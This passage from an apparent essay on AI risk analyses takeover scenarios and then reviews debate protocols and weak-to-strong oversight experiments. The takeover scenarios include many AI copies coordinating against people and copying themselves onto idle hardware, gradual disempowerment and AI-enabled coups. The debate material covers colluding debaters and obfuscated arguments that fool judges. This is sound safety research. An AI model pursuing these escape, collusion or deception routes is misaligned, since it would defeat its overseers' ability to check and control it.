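Newer estimates are of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people, or about 830 million if the company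 used all its computing power this way. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a fixed budget buys many more copies of an equally able model each year.

A copy counts as a worker only if it can do the whole job. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities remain uneven, and even 100 million copies could not finish a job if they all failed at the same step.

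Karnofsky's post assumes from the outset that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together, and it leaves the reasons for later. The largest assumption is that they will work together. Many people object that companies and governments would each have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That is true, but the dispute is about whether they would. Copies of one model might well share its aims, but models that rival companies train separately might not. No single company controls most of the hardware, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow.

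A plan is also harder to keep secret when more copies know about it. If each of 300 million copies had an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none did would be about 5%. But identical copies would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so either very many would reveal the plan or almost none would.

The copies would also need physical resources, since they run on servers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find safe hardware and human allies. By then, companies and armies may also have put AIs in charge of robots and weapons because it was useful. The AIs' strength would then depend mostly on what people had already put under their control. Keeping the number of AIs small would not fully solve the problem, because a single uncontrolled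 AI could copy itself onto the large amount of hardware left idle.

Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. Isolated incidents might not persuade the world to stop using AI. This is plausible, but near-human AIs would also make mistakes that human investigators could understand, and a superintelligence might avoid those mistakes.

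The argument shows that equal skill doesn't guarantee safety, but it still depends on a margin. Although no single AI has a margin over a skilled person, the AIs as a group have a very large one in numbers and working hours. That margin shrinks if people can rely on a good share of the AIs, because the rest must then be compared with humanity and its loyal AIs combined.

### Gradual disempowerment

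People could also lose control without any attack. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) listed a slow handover of power to AI as one route to a decisive advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a full theory, in which no AI has to seek power or plot with others.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also need human work and thought, which Kulveit and colleagues consider the more important reason. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms need workers and customers, which is why much of what the economy produces is what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any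 of these can refuse to cooperate. Ideologies need followers, so one that destroys its followers tends to die out.

AI could remove this dependence, and it needs little or no margin in skill to start. The company with five engineers might dismiss them because a model does the job nearly as well for a tenth of the price. A competitor that kept its engineers would have higher costs and might go out of business. If companies across the economy make such choices, people lose income and bargaining power, though nobody intended it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists the AI competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable".

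A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil income. They also argue that repairing one system can weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer starve when they lose their jobs, but they depend on a government that doesn't need them for revenue.

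The early stages might look like success. In a model the paper adapts from economists, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but stop influencing where the economy goes. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people must lose their influence with no realistic way ever to get it back, since delegating decisions is common and harmless as long as people can take them back.

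In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes that everyone would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, which by default means people, though perhaps very few. Well-aligned AIs could invest for these owners and warn them of any threat to their position. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reason to heed such warnings, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. Davidson therefore expects either a small elite holding power or ordinary trouble with misaligned AI, and guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either outcome.

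Defenders of the theory reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a person can legally own something without controlling it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of the English monarchy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once held absolute power but ended up as figureheads. The change was not entirely gradual, since Charles I was overthrown in a civil war and executed, but the example does show that a ruler can keep formal authority while losing real influence.

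Davidson also described a stronger version of the theory. In it, AIs don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, and hundreds of companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful AIs adopt the technology more slowly and lose ground. Davidson thought this was possible but wasn't convinced by it. He doubted that such mild misalignment could last for years while millions of AIs worked on fixing it.

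Others expect people to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have struck for limits on AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so a global and permanent loss of influence seems less likely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

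These objections make the outcome less certain, but they don't remove the mechanism. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, and think that elections could continue with less and less influence over decisions. It is still unclear whether votes will matter once the state no longer needs the voters, and oil states are only a rough guide.

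People also disagree about when to act. Davidson argues that action on a slow danger can wait, because people will understand it better as it unfolds and will have AI to help them. But this argument holds only if they act while they still have influence, and they will have the least influence when the evidence is clearest.

Most people would lose their influence whether a few owners kept control or nobody did. The dispute over whether an elite would keep control still matters greatly for prevention, because that elite could choose to reverse course.

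### When people misuse near-human AI

In the remaining case, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. Comparing the AI with the best human experts can be misleading here, because those experts may have no wish to attack anyone. A model much less capable than they are could still be far more capable than the person using it. The risk depends on how much more the attacker can do with the model than before, and whether that is enough to beat the defenders.

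Suppose an attacker needs skill D to get past the defences, and has skill A without AI and A + u with it. The AI makes the difference only if A < D ≤ A + u. A tiny improvement is therefore enough if the attacker was just below D, while even a large one is harmless if it leaves the attacker short of D. If defenders use AI to raise D by at least u, the attacker gains nothing.

Small improvements in ability can matter because many people fall just short of the skill an attack requires. If skill follows a bell curve and an attack requires someone four standard deviations above average, about 32 people in a million could do it. If AI raises everyone by one standard deviation, about 1,350 in a million could, or 43 times as many. The AI in this example only gives people abilities that others already have. Real skills may not follow a bell curve, and very few of the people able to carry out the attack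 would want to.

Governments and companies can also misuse AI, and their advantage may come mainly from resources. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. AI that can do their jobs adequately could make their consent unnecessary. Davidson worries more about such AI-assisted coups than about gradual disempowerment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* adds the danger of war involving new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or automated systems that undermine nuclear deterrence.

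The report also warns that the remedies can conflict. Watching everyone closely may stop a lone attacker, but it also gives a government the tools to control its own population. Giving defenders better AI avoids some of this conflict, if they can use it before attackers do.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Margin required | Baseline | Other conditions | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
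| Early attack by a misaligned AI | Enough in one dangerous skill | The world's defences against that skill | The AI is free to act and expects waiting to lower its chances | Defences hold against the strongest AI attacks in realistic tests |
| Many near-human copies | None per copy; very large in numbers | All of humanity with its loyal AIs | The copies share hostile aims, coordinate and secure hardware | AIs reliably expose or resist each other's plots, or people can always shut them down |
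| Gradual disempowerment | Small or none in skill; an advantage in cost | The workers, officials and creators whom AI replaces | Competition rewards replacing people, and they can't regain influence | AI does most work for decades, yet ordinary people can still overturn major decisions |
| Misuse by an individual or group | Enough to lift the attacker past the defences | The attacker without AI, and defenders with it | Someone intends harm and can get the AI and the materials | Attackers with AI succeed no more often than before against defenders who also have it |
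| Seizure of power by a leader | Small or none in skill; large in resources | The population and rival institutions | AI can replace soldiers and officials who would refuse | AI in official use reliably refuses illegal orders, or rivals with AI can stop the attempt |

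## Mathematical results on checking a stronger system

People could prevent several of these catastrophes if they could reliably check the work of an AI far more capable than themselves. In mathematics, people can often check work they couldn't have done.

### Checking can be easier than finding

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes 169 divisions, but checking the answer, 1009 × 1013, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

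The person checking doesn't need to know how the finder got the factors. The finder might have used luck, a huge computer or mathematics that no human has thought of, but a wrong answer still wouldn't multiply to the original number. The check therefore works no matter how much more capable the finder is than the checker.

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Many problems don't seem to have solutions that can be checked this quickly. For example, if a strong player claims that an opening move wins a long board game, knowing the move does little to confirm the claim, because the player must be able to win against every possible reply.

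A checker can sometimes do better by asking questions. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend claims the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether a swap took place. A friend who couldn't see any difference would be right half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the colour-blind person strong evidence that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference themselves.

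This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that such proofs work for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps. However, the result needs an exact mathematical definition of the task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that it fails if the computation can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing its rules. Human judgement, which is needed to decide questions such as whether a contract is fair, is such a black box.

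### Debate between two strong systems

Adding a second AI that argues against the first avoids this difficulty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs by having two of them answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors.

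Their example is counting primes. Suppose one AI, Alice, is asked how many primes are below 16 and answers seven. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The other AI, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges her count of three. Alice splits that half again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15, and Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the claim about 14–15, and Alice has to name the prime she says is there. If she names 15, the judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

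The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and 100 would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (more than 10³⁰). If a total is false, at least one of its parts must also be false, so Bob can always trace the error to a single number.

In general, Alice should win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, and the x's are the statements in order. Alice has some opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if Alice and Bob play perfectly. A polynomial-time judge who only inspects a finished solution can check only problems in NP.

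The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H correctly. Irving and colleagues call the mathematics an analogy and list further conditions for real debates. Training must bring the AIs close to perfect play, the AIs must not collude, and any evidence they reveal must be genuine. People must be able to judge the final step, though they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Above all, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether it is as an empirical question.

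Under the theorem, the debaters can be vastly stronger than the judge, but they must also be about as strong as each other, because otherwise Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Two copies of one model would be equally strong, but they may also be more likely to cooperate against the judge.

### Reducing the honest debater's work

The 2018 theory assumes perfect play, but an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win, more than any real AI could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest debater needs only about T log T steps for a task that takes T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

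In the simplest version of debate, Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a human judge rules only on that step. A person might settle a dispute over a 10,000-clause contract this way by reading a single clause. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the debate, which makes it harder for a debater to change its story partway through.

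Human judgements also vary from person to person. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out as badly designed. It has to predict what share of people would agree, such as three quarters. If the other AI objects, human raters look at that study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long task. The proof therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K². Even with K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgements for one disputed step, so a "constant" amount of human work can still be large. However, proofs of this kind often use far larger constants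 than practice requires.

The theorem also requires a written argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. It would therefore help the five engineers check a model that writes more than they can read, but not one whose ideas they could never follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might do work for which no human-checkable argument of manageable length exists. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they leave open what happens if those judgements are wrong on some questions.

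### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so researchers would prefer debates like the one about primes, in which Alice expands only the part that Bob challenges. But a dishonest Alice can then hide a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a number is prime. It is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither of them knows, but Alice claims it is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong without revealing the factors. Alice defends her claim by dividing all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into ten more, and the debate almost certainly ends on a claim that happens to be true. Alice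 then wins without knowing where the flaw was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in experiments with debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part to examine further and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns points if Bob's later estimates, or human judgement at the last step, contradict an earlier estimate in the direction she predicted.

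If one of ten parts is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which, Bob can give each part a 0.1 probability of being false. Alice will probably choose a true part, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same at the next level, the error is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that she can't find either.

The paper proves that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is obfuscated, there is a Bob who can win on average with somewhat more computation than Alice uses. An honest Alice can beat any Bob, but only if the problem breaks down into parts and she can answer every part correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

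For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that depends on every one of 100 steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case exactly one step always fails and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100.

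The protocol may reject a correct argument that is not stable enough. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it makes the AI less useful. A higher limit for ρ would let the protocol accept more arguments, but it would shrink the reward that an honest Alice can count on, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels of subdivision. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that reward is about one four-millionth of a point, so Bob's estimates must be correspondingly more precise. Bob's work also grows with the number of parts, q, in proportion to q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two parts and nearly 11 billion for ten.

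An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

All these protocols still need a capable opponent with an incentive to expose errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the need for an opponent in tasks whose answer stays the same when a small fraction of the underlying human judgements are wrong. A lone AI can change such an answer only by falsifying more than that fraction, so people can look for false judgements in a random sample. If at least 1% of the judgements are false, a sample of 300 has only about a 5% chance of containing none of the false ones, whether the task involves ten thousand judgements or ten million. The full protocol must also confirm that the AI asked the right questions. The paper cites a proof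 that no such method works for every task, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

A better-known result, proved by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. This seems to rule out reliable checking altogether. The title of a Max Planck Society press release about the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the proof.

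The proof builds on a result from the 1930s by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm-checker existed. One could take any program T and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker would reveal whether T stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

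The program in this argument doesn't need to be intelligent. T could be a few lines of code that search for a number with some unusual property. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of the argument to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. That theorem rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether a password checker accepts only one password. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* assumes only that a superintelligence could run any program. An ordinary laptop can do that too, as far as its memory allows, so the result is the same however large the gap between AI and human ability.

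The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, while a developer needs to know about one particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have proved that a whole operating system works as specified, and developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from operations that already have such proofs. A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove harmless, though it would then reject some safe ones.

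Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they conceded that people already run billions of programs without a guarantee of absolute safety, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be a superintelligence's abilities, which the theorem doesn't address.

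### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case of checking that doesn't weaken as the margin grows came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 150 years, so Alpöge and Claude together had a clear margin over every earlier attempt.

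The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At five thousand lines a day, the five engineers would need more than nine years just to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

The certification had four parts. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but a false step still breaks the rules, however clever its author is.

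Another mathematician, Rubinstein, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also began writing a readable explanation, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen important statements. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why.

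This confidence depends on the checker being sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a Lean bug, since fixed, that allowed a bogus proof to pass. A more capable AI would be better at finding such bugs, so the gap between AI and human ability could matter again here. But people can examine a checker for years, and can write several independently. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

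### The need for an exact statement

A proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it contains. People have to make sure it is the statement they wanted. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written proofs need tests for this before anyone relies on them.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof. Human experts needed to understand only that statement and the definitions behind it. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The result ran to 13 million lines, and people wrote only one of them, the statement of the goal.

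Some useful facts about software are just as easy to state. For example, a compression program must be able to restore every file exactly. But a program could do that and also send each file to a stranger, unless another statement rules this out. The engineers want to know that the software won't harm the company, and nobody has an exact definition of that. The containment proof treats harm as a single labelled instruction in a program, whereas harm to a company depends on who uses the software, what they use it for and how other people respond. A proof about software also relies on a mathematical model of the computer and its surroundings, and can't show that the model matches reality.

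Questions about the AI itself are harder still. Researchers have no agreed way to express "this model is honest" or "it would not seize power if it could" in terms of the billions of numbers that make up a neural network. If developers use a simpler statement instead, an AI could satisfy it without doing what they wanted, and a more capable AI would be better at finding ways to do so.

Stating requirements exactly could still reduce the engineers' work. If they required a proof that no unauthorised account can read customer records, they might read fifty lines of requirements instead of fifty thousand lines of code. But they would have to judge whether the requirements left anything out.

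## Experiments in which weaker supervisors oversee stronger models

When nobody can specify exactly what an AI's work must achieve, people have to judge the work themselves. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for methods that would let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger AI well, or train it well despite judging it badly. The most direct test would have people supervise an AI far more capable than any human, but then nobody could check which of their judgments were right.

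Researchers simulate the gap between AI and human ability by choosing questions whose answers they know and assigning a supervisor without access to those answers. The supervisor is either a person who lacks some of the information or a small AI model that stands in for humans. The researchers then compare the supervisor's verdicts with the correct answers.

The lessons of such an experiment depend on whether the supervisor lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. The five engineers might be unable to judge a change because they haven't seen the rest of the program, in which case the AI can close the gap by showing them the relevant lines. Quoting lines won't help if they can already see the whole program and still can't follow why the change is safe. A superintelligence would exceed people in both knowledge and reasoning ability, but a gap in knowledge is much easier to create in an experiment.

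### People working with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It uses a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade those answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version that used an answer key instead of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant built by Anthropic. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes for each question.

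On the exam questions, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score alone was 66%. On the story questions, people averaged 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, which reached 67% alone. Pooling the answers of four assisted people raised the scores to 78% on the exams and 86% on the stories. Experts would probably score about 90% on the exams, and people with unlimited time have scored 94% on the stories.

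Both tests mainly created a gap in knowledge. Participants could have answered the story questions with enough time to read, and they often asked the assistant for a quotation that they could then find in the text. On the exams, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a separate conversation to check whether its answers were consistent. When the researchers gave the assistant the exam questions directly, it scored 57%, the same as the average person. The assistant therefore had little or no overall advantage on the exams, and the improvement came from combining its strengths with the participants' own.

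The samples were also small, with five people taking each test. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each group because that person outperformed the model without its help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, whereas a real supervisor of a superhuman AI would not get that feedback.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying than their average score. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

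### Weak judges of debates

A second AI might expose such claims, so researchers have tested debate with real models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI models read a science-fiction story and argued over three rounds for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the arguments and some quotations, each with a label showing whether a program had found it in the text.

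The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. AI judges did so 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. An AI judge that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap in knowledge.

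The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and keep the most convincing. The judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. The extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, perhaps because the story contained better evidence for the right answer. Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

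The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the quotation checker. AI judges were less accurate when debaters argued without quotations, because a debater with the false answer could more easily lie about the story. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need their own verifiable evidence, such as experimental data. The five engineers could check a quoted line of code in the same way, but there may be no short quotation that settles a claim about how a million lines behave together.

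The same researchers found no such benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. They had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge and reasoning questions before a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this difference more systematically in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models of varying strength served as judges. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

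| Judge | Debaters have an article the judge can't see | Judge has the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Debate no better than answering alone | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

The middle two judges give the best evidence about a gap in ability, since the weakest may have been too weak to follow the arguments and there was no gap between the strongest and the debaters. If debate had no effect, a gain at least as large as GPT-3.5's would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which is weak evidence in a study that made many comparisons. On questions that combined text and images, there was also no clear difference between a debate and a direct answer. Where there was an article, giving it to the judge worked better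 than any debate, even for the weakest judge.

The results probably differ because a judge who can't read the story has to rely on the debaters, while a judge with the same information can ignore them. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments. Neither study trained its debaters through debate, as the theory requires, so the poor results don't refute the theory, and the good results are only weak evidence of how debaters would behave after long training to win.

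Debate still had one advantage on these harder questions. Kenton and colleagues also analyzed only the cases where an AI had argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The AI chose correctly on 84% of the questions with no hidden article. A judge who heard only this AI usually agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. A judge who also heard an opponent rejected more of the wrong answers, but somewhat more of the right ones too.

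Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer is right 84 times but catches none of the 16 errors. A judge who catches eight errors and wrongly rejects eight correct answers is also right 84 times. If developers train the AI on these verdicts, the first judge rewards all 16 errors, while the second penalises half of them.

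### Strong models that learn from weak labels

Supervisors might not need to judge every case correctly if the AI can work out what they were trying to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many errors. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model just copied the labels, it would be no better than the small model. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its score as a ceiling.

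The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one test with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that identified 56.6% of them correctly. A much stronger model scored 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. So the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 41.5%.

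A student with a higher PGR isn't always more accurate. Another model had a PGR of about 58% with the same teacher but identified only 60.7% of the pictures, because it reached just 63.7% even when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 100% would mean only that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest, so the teachers were weaker in both knowledge and reasoning. Results varied greatly by task.

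| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even at very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at some small gaps, but near zero with the smallest teachers | Falls | Using models of intermediate size as successive teachers |
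| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Changes little | Extra training on the replies themselves added 10 to 20 points |

Predicting human preferences is the task that matters most for current practice, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it. Chess is the closest of the tasks to a pure test of reasoning, and training on a weaker model's labels failed there when the gap between the models was wide, much as debate gave little help when judges lacked ability. But a gap in reasoning can't fully explain the failures, since the method did worst at predicting preferences.

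The chess result is also relevant to the proposal in *Superintelligence of the gaps* that each AI should supervise one only slightly more capable than itself. In chess, placing two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student improved the result. The same approach helped only a little on the language tests in early trials, and it didn't help at all on the preference tests.

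The confidence method rewards the student for keeping its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. Students trained this way copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, but the method didn't help on every test, and it could reinforce the student's own confident mistakes. Of the methods the research group EleutherAI tried in a follow-up, only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

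### Why a student can outperform its teacher

The large model had often learned most of what it needed before the experiment began, so the weak supervisor's labels only had to show it which task to do. Similarly, someone who already speaks a language well can learn from a poor teacher's marking that an exercise is about grammar, without picking up the teacher's bad grammar. Whether the large model also learns the supervisor's errors depends on how easy those errors are to predict.

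*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes this more precise by proving that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they still disagree after training. If the teacher's error is 10 and the remaining disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no disagreement left, and therefore no guaranteed improvement. The paper also finds that the teacher must do well on new cases and have a realistic level of confidence.

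More labels from the teacher can make the student worse. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear models, which are far simpler than language models. They found that a student with exactly its teacher's capacity could still outperform the teacher, but only when the number of labelled examples was in the right range. With too few, the student learned too little, and with too many, it also learned the teacher's errors. They cite a study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labels eventually removed the gain in language models too. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to predict preferences. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through all the labels once.

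Developers can control the number of labels. But they would have trouble finding the best stopping point without correct answers to measure the student against, which they wouldn't have for superhuman work.

### Weak models as critics

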